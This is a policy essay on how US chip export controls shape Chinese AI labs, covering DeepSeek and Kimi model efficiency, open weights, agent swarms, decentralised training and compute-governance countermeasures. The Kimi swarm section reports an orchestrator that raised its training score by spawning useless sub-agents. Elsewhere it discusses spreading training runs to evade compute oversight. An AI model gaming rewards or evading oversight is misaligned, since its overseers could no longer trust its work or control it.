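Many participants in the debate would gain from the policies they favour. Nvidia earns money from every chip it is allowed to sell to China. Anthropic supports controls that would leave its Chinese competitors with less compute. American cloud companies would gain customers if Washington steered Chinese demand for rented compute to them. In China, Huawei and Alibaba's chip business benefit when Nvidia cannot sell there. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but the 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief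 executive, Jensen Huang, that China was "very, very close" to Nvidia, for example, deserves less weight than the production figures, which contradict it.

AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if the United States wants to slow down AI, it must make sure China shows similar restraint. Export controls can impose some of that restraint without China's agreement, as long as Chinese developers need American chips. A negotiated limit could last longer, but each side would have to check how much compute the other was using. American officials can use sales and customs records to estimate how many Nvidia chips have reached China. But they have no sales records for Huawei's chips, and their estimates of Huawei's 2026 production differ by a factor of more than two.

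## Open models and teams of agents at Chinese AI laboratories

Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips than their American rivals, but they build models that come close to the best American ones. They publish methods for getting more work out of each chip, and they let anyone download their models. One laboratory, Moonshot AI, also trains its models to direct large teams of agents. The chip controls explain some of the work on efficiency, less of the openness and very little of the interest in agents, although people often cite them as the reason for all three.

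### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing power

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's engineers designed the model around the limits of their hardware's memory, computing speed and links between chips. They trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for China after the first controls.

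The largest saving came from using only part of the model at a time. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. V3 has 671 billion weights but divides most of them among small networks called experts. A component called a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Each token uses only 37 billion weights, or 5.5 per cent of the total. At roughly two operations per active weight, V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 1.3 trillion.

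This method saves arithmetic but not storage, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be ready. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run such models, explains that developers usually penalise uneven choices during training. DeepSeek instead adjusted the routing in small fixed steps. Tokens must also travel between machines to reach their experts, which the H800's slower links made harder. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) devotes several sections to this problem and describes a schedule that keeps chips calculating while data is in transit.

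V3 also compresses its working memory. When a model writes text, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. V3 instead stores one much shorter list per token and recovers the keys and values from it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that this reduces the memory needed by up to 93.3 per cent, so the space that held one long conversation could hold about 15. Recovering the keys and values adds little work because engineers can merge this step with calculations the model already does.

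Finally, V3 does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. At 16 bits, its weights would fill about 1,340 gigabytes, or 17 H800s with 80 gigabytes each. At 8 bits, they fit on nine, and the chips have half as much data to move. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors can build up. DeepSeek kept some calculations in higher precision to prevent this.

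Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the cost at about $5.5 million, assuming about $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so it is much less than the full cost of developing V3. A dense model of the same size, trained on the same text with equally busy chips, would have taken about 18 times as long, or nearly three years, though it would probably have been better.

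### Larger models after V3

Later Chinese models kept V3's basic design but are much larger. The figures for Moonshot's models come from its technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026), and those for DeepSeek's V4 Pro come from a commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

| Model | Year | Total weights | Active for each token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
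| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

K3 takes each of V3's methods further. It sends each token to 16 of 896 experts and stores its weights in about 4 bits each. In three quarters of its attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier text, it replaces the growing store of keys and values with a summary of fixed size. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the work in standard attention but only doubles it in these layers. Because the summary loses detail, every fourth attention layer still attends to the whole text, using DeepSeek's compression method. Moonshot AI estimates in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that these changes and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into performance.

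Moonshot used these gains to build a more powerful model rather than a cheaper one. K3 activates more than three times as many weights per token as K2 did. It costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 sharply with R1, the low-cost reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3's design. Moonshot also did not train K3 only on weak chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that, according to the American government, the company bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import, and rented time on foreign clouds.

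### How much scarcity explains

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, attributes the company's focus on efficiency to scarcity. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Zhang said in early 2026, in remarks that Gordon quotes. This explanation fits the theory of directed technical change, although companies like to tell stories of ingenuity under pressure. Chips have no good substitute in training, so a shortage should lead engineers to get more out of each one, much as manufacturers learned to use less of the rare earths that China withheld.

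DeepSeek's work on moving data between machines is the most convincing example, because American rules directly caused the H800's slow links. The case is weaker for dividing a model into experts. Google researchers published GShard, a large model of this kind, in 2020, two years before the chip controls, and Meta used experts in Llama 4 despite having plenty of chips. Any company that pays for computing power has a reason to save it, and scarcity only strengthens that reason.

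DeepSeek may also have had more chips than the story suggests. Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China for about a year and sold "an enormous number" of its China-market chips. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in that period. Allen adds that DeepSeek could not admit to using H100s without confessing to breaking American law. Its published account of its hardware may therefore be incomplete.

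Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the response more broadly in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it. They examined the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They measured how forking changed relative to the week before each event, in China and the United States, for language-model projects and for other software.

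Weekly copying of language-model projects rose by 143 copies per 1,000 projects in the China-linked data and by 12 in the American data. The gap was widest around the time of the export controls, which fits the idea that Chinese programmers turned to models they could run and modify themselves when foreign technology became less reliable.

Jin and colleagues separated the two countries crudely, by inferring a programmer's location from the time of day. They assigned activity up to hour 17 to China and later activity to the United States. If these are hours of Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" data include the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The Chinese group also covers 18 hours of the day and the American group only six. If copying were spread evenly over the day, an equal rise everywhere would look three times as large for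 China. The measured rise was 12 times as large, so the difference in hours alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Part of the rise after the October 2022 controls may just be people returning to work, because the week before the controls largely coincided with China's National Day holiday. Comparing language-model projects with other software should correct for the holiday, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction. DeepSeek's release of V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, also gave Chinese programmers an obvious reason to copy language-model code that had nothing to do with the controls.

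Jin and colleagues also searched AI papers for terms related to saving compute, such as model compression and efficient inference. After the 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on these subjects rose relative to the American number. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's AI papers, and Chinese AI research was growing faster overall. Their data also begin in 2022, too late to show whether the trend started before the controls. They write only that the controls are "associated with" these changes, and their evidence does not support a stronger claim.

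### Why Chinese laboratories release their weights

K3's launch showed one way a shortage of chips can encourage openness. Within three days, user requests were approaching the limits of Moonshot's clusters. The company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and reserved its computing power for existing customers, The Standard reports. But it went ahead and released the weights, which let companies with spare chips run K3 for their own users.

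Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes this as unlocking compute that other people have paid for. Moonshot gains influence and can still sell its own service. American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies do not obviously apply when an American host offers K3 to American customers, because the host is not renting anything to Moonshot.

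Chan also says that the controls make this strategy more attractive but do not fully explain it. Meta, which was under no embargo, popularised open weights when it released Llama in 2023. A company that trails the leaders can use free models to win users and attract outside developers, whatever its supply of chips. The Chinese government encouraged open collaboration in its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and its five-year plan of 2021 made open-source software part of national policy. The 2021 plan is weaker evidence that China chose openness independently of embargoes, because by then American sanctions had cut Huawei off from parts of Google's Android and the company was building an open alternative.

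The case therefore only partly passes the second of the four tests. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have released many models, as companies elsewhere did. The controls probably made them more willing to release their best models, because the companies could not serve all the demand themselves.

### Copies that nobody can recall

At 4 bits per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once someone has downloaded it, Moonshot cannot delete the copy, correct a fault in it or see what the owner does with it. The owner can also train the model further, for example to weaken its safeguards.

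American companies keep much more control over closed models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Nobody could switch K3 off for everyone, and the episode gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model they can keep.

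Encryption software set a precedent in the 1990s. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only weakened versions. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for three years but brought no charges. Supporters published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version to rebuild the software. American companies complained that they were losing foreign sales. In 2000 the government removed most of the limits.

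The US government has even less authority over K3 than it had over PGP, because K3's developer, Moonshot, is Chinese. It could still forbid American companies to host or use the model. The hardware K3 needs also gives governments more influence over its use than they had over encryption. PGP ran on a home computer, while Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked AI chips, and a government can find and regulate many of the companies that own such machines. This influence will shrink if smaller models can eventually match K3.

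The need for control depends on what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested K3's hacking ability in July 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it six or seven times in ten. On a harder test of attacks on a web browser's code, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which the best closed models reached on about half of the 41 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

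These tests also understate what a released model may eventually do, because its users keep improving it. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that outside developers had adapted from such models. The best adaptations often matched or beat the official models on standard tests. Their advantage shrank as model size increased, so outsiders may find a model as large as K3 harder to improve.

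On the fourth test, openness makes a technology easier to examine but harder to restrain. American researchers can examine K3's weights, which they cannot do with a closed Chinese model, though Moonshot has not released the model's training data. But Moonshot, Beijing and Washington all have less power to restrain K3's users than they would if it ran only on Moonshot's servers.

### Distillation and continued dependence

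Accounts of Chinese laboratories overcoming an embargo through innovation usually omit distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This training takes far less compute than was needed to make the stronger model capable of producing those answers.

Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax of illicitly distilling its models. Anthropic competes with all five companies, so it has an interest in the accusation. Distillation is also a normal technique when a developer uses its own models. DeepSeek used it to improve V3 with answers from R1, and Moonshot trained nine specialised teacher models and combined their skills in K3.

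If the accusations are right, part of the Chinese progress depends on American models, and American companies can limit that part by detecting and closing suspicious accounts, though they cannot undo training already done. Distillation cannot explain all of the progress, because K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Gordon reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

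### How Kimi's agent swarms work

Moonshot introduced its "agent swarm" in early 2026 with K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6 and K3. A main agent, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time. Each sub-agent has its own working memory and returns only its results. According to Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, a swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, reports that K2.6 raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

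The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains how Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a score for each. Moonshot did not train the sub-agents during this process. If all the agents had learned at once, Moonshot could not have told from a wrong final answer which one had made the mistake.

The score combined the quality of the answer with bonuses for creating sub-agents and for sub-agents finishing their work. Without the bonus for creating sub-agents, the orchestrator tended to do everything alone. With only that bonus, it could raise its score by creating many useless sub-agents, so Moonshot also rewarded finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced both bonuses to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the answer counted.

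Moonshot also limited how long the swarm could take. It measured this in critical steps:

critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (the main agent's steps + the slowest sub-agent's steps)

In the invented example below, a single agent would need 54 steps for a task. With sub-agents, the main agent spends one step assigning the work.

| Division of the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
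| One agent | 54 | 54 |
| Three sub-agents taking 10, 12 and 32 steps | 55 | 33 |
| Three sub-agents taking 18 steps each | 55 | 19 |
| Six sub-agents taking 15 steps each, with some repeated work | 91 | 16 |

The last arrangement does best on this measure, although it takes almost 70 per cent more work than a single agent. A laboratory mainly concerned with saving chips would have limited the total work instead. Moonshot's stated aim was speed, and on WideSearch, a test of gathering information from many sources, the swarm reached the same quality as a single agent 3 to 4.5 times faster.

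The swarm also gave better answers on BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find online. K2.5 scored 60.6 per cent with one agent and 78.4 per cent with a swarm. But a single agent scored 74.9 per cent when it cleared its working memory each time it filled up. Most of the swarm's advantage on this test may therefore come from keeping each agent's memory short, which a single agent can also do.

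### Whether scarce chips favour agents

The argument that scarcity favours teams of agents starts with how little data agents need to exchange. Chips that together run one copy of a large model have to exchange data constantly, whereas agents exchange only instructions and results. If 50 agents each return a report of 2,000 tokens, the reports total less than half a megabyte of text, which a home internet connection could carry in about a second. A country with many weak or scattered clusters could therefore spread a team of agents across them, much as owners of ordinary computers could divide up a code-breaking task.

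However, each cluster still has to run a whole model. Moonshot advises running K3 on at least 64 linked chips, so the links within each cluster must still be fast, and only the connections between clusters can be slow. Smaller models would strengthen the argument, but they are less capable agents.

The larger objection is that teams use more computing power. Suppose one agent finishes a task by writing 1 million tokens, while each agent in a team of 50 writes 200,000 because the agents repeat some searches and check one another's work. The table uses K3's output price and measured speed of about 33 tokens per second. It leaves out the orchestrator and the cost of reading.

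| | One agent | Fifty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1 million | 10 million |
| Time | 8.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Cost | $15 | $150 |

The team of agents finishes five times sooner but writes ten times as many tokens. That makes sense for a company with idle chips and a customer who wants results quickly, but not for one that has just stopped taking subscriptions because its clusters are full.

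Shorter texts offset some of this extra work. In standard attention, an agent that writes 1 million tokens makes about 500 billion comparisons between tokens, and 50 agents that write 200,000 each make about a trillion in total. The comparisons only double, while the rest of the work rises tenfold. A team could even save compute if its members divided the original million tokens without repeating any work, but in practice they often repeat it. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, found that K2.5 ran more agents at once than any other model but saved no more time by doing so than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

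Moonshot has separately tried to reduce the number of tokens its models use. In one method, it alternates between training a model to answer within a token limit and letting it write as much as it needs. This shortened an earlier model's answers by 25 to 30 per cent with little loss of quality. A shortage of chips should encourage this kind of invention, which counters the heavy token use of a large swarm of agents.

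American laboratories, which have ample chips, also build teams of agents. Anthropic described its multi-agent research system in 2025, and Moonshot cites that work in the K2.5 report. A laboratory can therefore take an interest in agents without being short of chips. Swarms may look like a Chinese speciality partly because Moonshot publishes more about them. Of the industrial systems in the review of orchestration methods, K2.5 was the only one whose developer openly described training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. American companies may also train orchestrators this way without disclosing it.

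Scarcity could still affect how much Chinese laboratories rely on agents, even if it did not give them the idea. The best evidence would be the share of compute a laboratory spends on agent teams before and after it loses access to chips. The American limits on renting chips abroad, in force since November 2026, create such a loss for companies that depended on rented chips. If scarcity favours agents, these companies should now expand their agent teams. But agent teams use extra tokens, so the companies are more likely to ration them.

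## Training one AI model across many sites

Agents in separate data centres can work together because they exchange little more than short messages. Training a single model is harder to spread across sites because all the chips have to keep updating the same weights. Since 2023 researchers have found ways for distant sites to do this with far less communication. A country short of chips might use these methods to combine the hardware it has at different sites, and other governments might then misjudge how large a model it can train.

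### Why training normally needs chips in one place

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of a batch of text. Each group calculates how to change the weights so that the model predicts its text better. The groups then average their changes, which keeps all the copies identical before the next batch. Chips may have to update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

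Special networks inside a data centre can carry 3.2 trillion bits a second between machines, while home internet connections typically upload about 60 million. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years, because the run would need some 235,000 exchanges of about eight days each.

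### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each site train alone for long periods between exchanges. The method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
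4. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Each site replaces its copy with the updated model, and the next round begins.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one site moves it to 1.20 and another to 1.10. The average change is 0.15, so simple averaging would set the shared weight to 1.15. DiLoCo also takes earlier rounds into account, so if those rounds also raised the weight, the new value may be somewhat higher than 1.15. Douillard and colleagues found that this adjustment, called momentum, worked much better than simple averaging.

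If a training step takes c seconds and an exchange takes s seconds, the share of time that the chips spend training is

H × c ÷ (H × c + s)

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which each step takes 4 seconds and each exchange takes 60 seconds. The table applies these times to a run of 64,000 steps, the length of the main DiLoCo experiment.

| Local steps per exchange (H) | Number of exchanges | Time spent training | Length of the run |
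|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 6% | 47 days |
| 10 | 6,400 | 40% | 7.4 days |
| 100 | 640 | 87% | 3.4 days |
| 500 | 128 | 97% | 3.1 days |

Most of the time saving comes from raising H to a hundred steps. Raising it further mainly reduces the amount of data the sites send.

Exchanging less often lets the copies drift further apart, which makes their average a less reliable guide to what the model should learn. Douillard and colleagues measured this effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and found it was only 2.9 per cent higher when sites exchanged every 1,000 steps than every 50. With eight sites and exchanges every 500 steps, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training with the same compute and text. But the largest model they tested had only 400 million weights.

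Later experiments with more varied settings gave worse results. Epoch AI concludes from them that dividing a run among eight sites has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of an ordinary one. Kryś and colleagues point out that the method works better as models grow, so the loss may be smaller for the largest ones. This loss is separate from the time spent waiting for exchanges, so a network can keep its chips busy 95 per cent of the time and still make less progress per calculation than a single data centre would.

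### What developers have trained this way

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first model with 10 billion weights trained across the world. The start-up Prime Intellect ran the project on up to 112 Nvidia H100s at once, provided by 30 contributors. Groups of eight chips trained for 38 minutes between exchanges of updates. When all the groups were in the United States, an exchange took less than two minutes, so the chips spent 96 per cent of their time training. That share fell to 83 per cent when the groups were on three continents, because an exchange then took nearly eight minutes. The system kept running when single groups left, but when four out of 12 dropped out together, the team chose to restart from a saved copy.

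INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta had trained two models in the usual way on the same amount of text. The one with 7 billion weights scored 35.1 per cent, and the one with 13 billion scored 46.9 per cent. INTELLECT-1's score fell between theirs, as its size would suggest, though Meta's models were already more than a year old.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run, with 72 billion weights. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join over the internet, and about 17 participants contributed to each round. To reduce traffic, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight changes, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder to add to later rounds. Each change sent also needed a 12-bit label to show where it belonged, so 64 × 14 = 896 bits replaced the usual 4,096 × 32 = 131,072,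 a 146-fold reduction. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on three of the other six tests that Lidin and colleagues used, and about the same or slightly better on the rest. These results don't isolate the effect of the training method, because Covenant-72B was also trained on newer and probably better data. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the largest open training run over the internet roughly matched a model that was almost three years old.

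Another weakness of DiLoCo is that every site must wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google's solution, in which a central program waits briefly for slower sites, then collects changes from whichever are ready. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 billion bits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional exchanges over similar distances. In a separate comparison, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 per cent on standard tests, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

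*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also covers hardware failures. It simulates a system of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means a chip fails every 26 seconds on average. Conventional training used 58 per cent of the available chip time for useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips, compared with 88 per cent for training split across eight decoupled groups of chips.

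The same team trained a model on two generations of Google chips at once, with the slowest group of chips running at least 18 per cent behind the fastest. When all the groups waited for one another, they wasted 16 per cent of their time. With the new method they wasted almost none, and the model did about as well on tests. The method could help a developer with a mixture of old and new chips. But the model had only 2 billion weights, and Google designed both kinds of chip and the software for them. Combining Nvidia and Huawei chips would be harder, because each company has its own software.

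Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the earlier training on text, because most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, and the sites making those attempts only have to send back text and scores. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how an open network trained a model with 32 billion weights this way. Kryś and colleagues mention an outside evaluation in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though the network may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect then trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

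### How far these runs are from the largest ones

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token of text. The table uses this formula for every model except xAI's Grok 4, whose estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Grok 4 was the largest known training run in 2025, and developers have probably exceeded it since.

| Model | How its developer trained it | Total operations | Grok 4's compute relative to it |
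|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | On 16,000 H100s belonging to Meta | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 14 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | On xAI's own large cluster | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Most of this gap comes from the number of chips, since Meta had about 140 times as many as INTELLECT-1's contributors. The two used their chips with similar efficiency. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey, reports that Meta got 38 to 43 per cent of the theoretical speed out of its chips while training Llama 3. INTELLECT-1's contributors got 36 to 41 per cent.

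Training runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs have grown about fivefold. Epoch AI calculates that the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that open networks can gather enough chips. It thinks these networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, judging by the largest volunteer computing project and by Bitcoin. At the low end of that range, they would remain far behind conventional runs. Past growth is also a poor guide, because the early projects were tiny. By mid-2025 the main start-ups had raised about $145 million in total, less than the cost of one large data centre.

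### Linked data centres and open networks

People often use "distributed" and "decentralised" training interchangeably. Kryś and colleagues propose reserving "distributed" for training by a single organisation that links several data centres, and "decentralised" for training by many independent contributors with no central coordinator.

Large companies already train single models across multiple data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. In 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI has worked out how a company could link 23 sites in the eastern United States that together draw 10 gigawatts. A dedicated fibre network 4,800 kilometres long would let the sites exchange changes to the model after every batch in about a quarter of a second, slowing training by at most 5 per cent. The network would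 cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. A company that can afford its own cables therefore doesn't need DiLoCo to link its sites.

The sites of such a system would be hard to hide, because each would use at least 300 megawatts and the company would need building permits, grid connections and cables along major roads. Satellite photographs would show the sites, but not whether they were training one model together or several separate ones. A government that judged a rival by its largest single site could badly underestimate the largest model the rival could train.

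Small computing sites are harder to detect than large ones, but each contributes very little to a leading AI model, whereas a single small centrifuge plant can supply a bomb programme. Training such a model would take a great many sites, each with staff, suppliers and payments, so the whole project would be harder to hide than any single site.

The two categories also leave out a single owner with many small sites. How easily outsiders can detect a project depends mostly on the size of its sites. The number of owners affects whether anyone can stop it, because a company or government that owns all the sites can shut them down, while participants in an open network can carry on after others leave.

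### Whether chip controls encourage it

American companies link data centres mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and that power companies are wary of signing very large contracts with a single customer. It expects developers to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power. Chinese developers have less reason to spread out in search of electricity, because China has ample power and some transmission lines that can carry more than 10 gigawatts.

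A chip shortage has mixed effects. Suppose a developer has 80,000 chips, spends 5 per cent of training time exchanging data between sites, and loses a third of its compute by splitting a run across eight sites.

| Arrangement | Chips available for one run | Equivalent number in a single data centre |
|---|---|---|
| All chips at one site | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Eight linked sites with 10,000 chips each | 80,000 | about 51,000 |
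| One of the eight sites on its own | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A developer that can choose where to put its chips should keep them together, and wasting 29,000 of them matters more when chips are scarce. If its chips are already scattered and it cannot move them, linking the sites gives it five times as much compute for one model. Chip controls can scatter a developer's hardware, for example by leading it to rent in several countries or buy several kinds of chip. The controls may therefore indirectly encourage linked training, even though they also make its inefficiency a bigger problem.

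A developer with scattered chips can also train on its best cluster and use the rest to serve customers, run agents or generate the attempts needed for reinforcement learning, much as ByteDance and Tencent planned to divide work between their Nvidia and Huawei chips. Each cluster then does work that suits it, and the developer avoids the difficulty of making different chips train one model together.

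Google's researchers, who had plenty of chips, developed DiLoCo to cope with failures and use spare capacity in different places, not in response to the controls. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI wanted to build models without depending on the largest companies. None of these developers was under an embargo, so their results show only that the method is available to embargoed developers. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can quickly adopt any improvement that open networks make, which limits how much such improvements help others catch up.

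### Compute thresholds

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing compute over data or algorithms: large training runs use noticeable amounts of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and officials can count computing operations.

Some laws therefore apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, including risk assessments and incident reports, on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold, so no open network in the table comes near either one. At the recent growth rate of 20-fold a year, an open network could reach the European threshold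 in 2027. But by then a model trained with that much compute would be far behind the leading ones, and regulators would have less reason to worry about it.

These thresholds already depend on developers' honesty. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. Spreading a training run over several sites makes checking harder, because someone has to recognise the parts as one project and add up their compute. American officials had a similar problem with clusters in the 1990s, when they set limits for single computers. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips partly avoids this problem by counting linked data centres together.

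Kryś and colleagues also worry that a dangerous model could become harder to shut down. Even when anyone can download a model's weights, governments can still regulate the owners of the large clusters needed to run it. A network with no central point could remove that option. But Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training network in 2025, and the one that trained Covenant-72B was not fully decentralised either. A validator chose which contributions to accept, and participants exchanged their changes through storage owned by Cloudflare, an American company. A government could have put pressure on the validator or on Cloudflare.

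Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralisation. It could prevent a few companies from holding too much power, and it could let hospitals and other owners of private data help train a model without handing the data over. They expect export controls to remain useful, because the new methods change where developers can use chips without reducing how many they need. Each site in a DiLoCo run still has to hold and train a whole copy of the model, which takes closely connected chips with fast memory. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest that export controls pay more attention to memory and to the links inside each machine.

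### Countermeasures and their limits

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that spreading a large training run over many sites is feasible but costs more, and that efficiency falls steeply as the scale grows. This inefficiency helps regulators because a developer who spreads out a run needs more chips for the same result, and a register of who owns AI chips would cover those chips wherever they were. Rahman therefore considers chip tracking one of the most effective countermeasures, along with whistleblower rewards and ordinary intelligence work.

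| Measure | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns large numbers of chips | Needs the cooperation of chipmakers and governments |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who rents large amounts of compute | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Power and heat monitoring | Large data centres | Cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Inspections | What is happening at a particular site | Take many staff and need legal access |
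| Whistleblower programmes | Projects that outsiders cannot see | Someone has to know enough and be willing to report it |

Ansari considers power monitoring and inspections feasible today and a chip register feasible soon. A register is practical partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Meters built into the chips could count operations directly, but they might take up to four years to develop and another four to become common. Many chips without meters would still be in use then.

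Most of these measures work best for a government overseeing developers in its own country. The Chinese government could require Chinese companies to register their chips and could inspect any site, so spreading training across many sites would not free them from its control. The US government has no such powers in China. It can trace some American chips, and location checks might help with new ones, but a register of Huawei's chips would need Chinese cooperation. A Chinese whistleblower who contacted a foreign government would also risk severe punishment.

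Chinese and American officials could exchange registers and allow inspections as part of an agreement to limit training. If the agreement restricted only the size of individual data centres, either side could comply and still train a larger model by linking several of them. The limits would have to apply to the total compute used to train each model, and inspectors would need to know roughly how many advanced chips each country had.

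## Whether systems of many agents are harder to monitor and align

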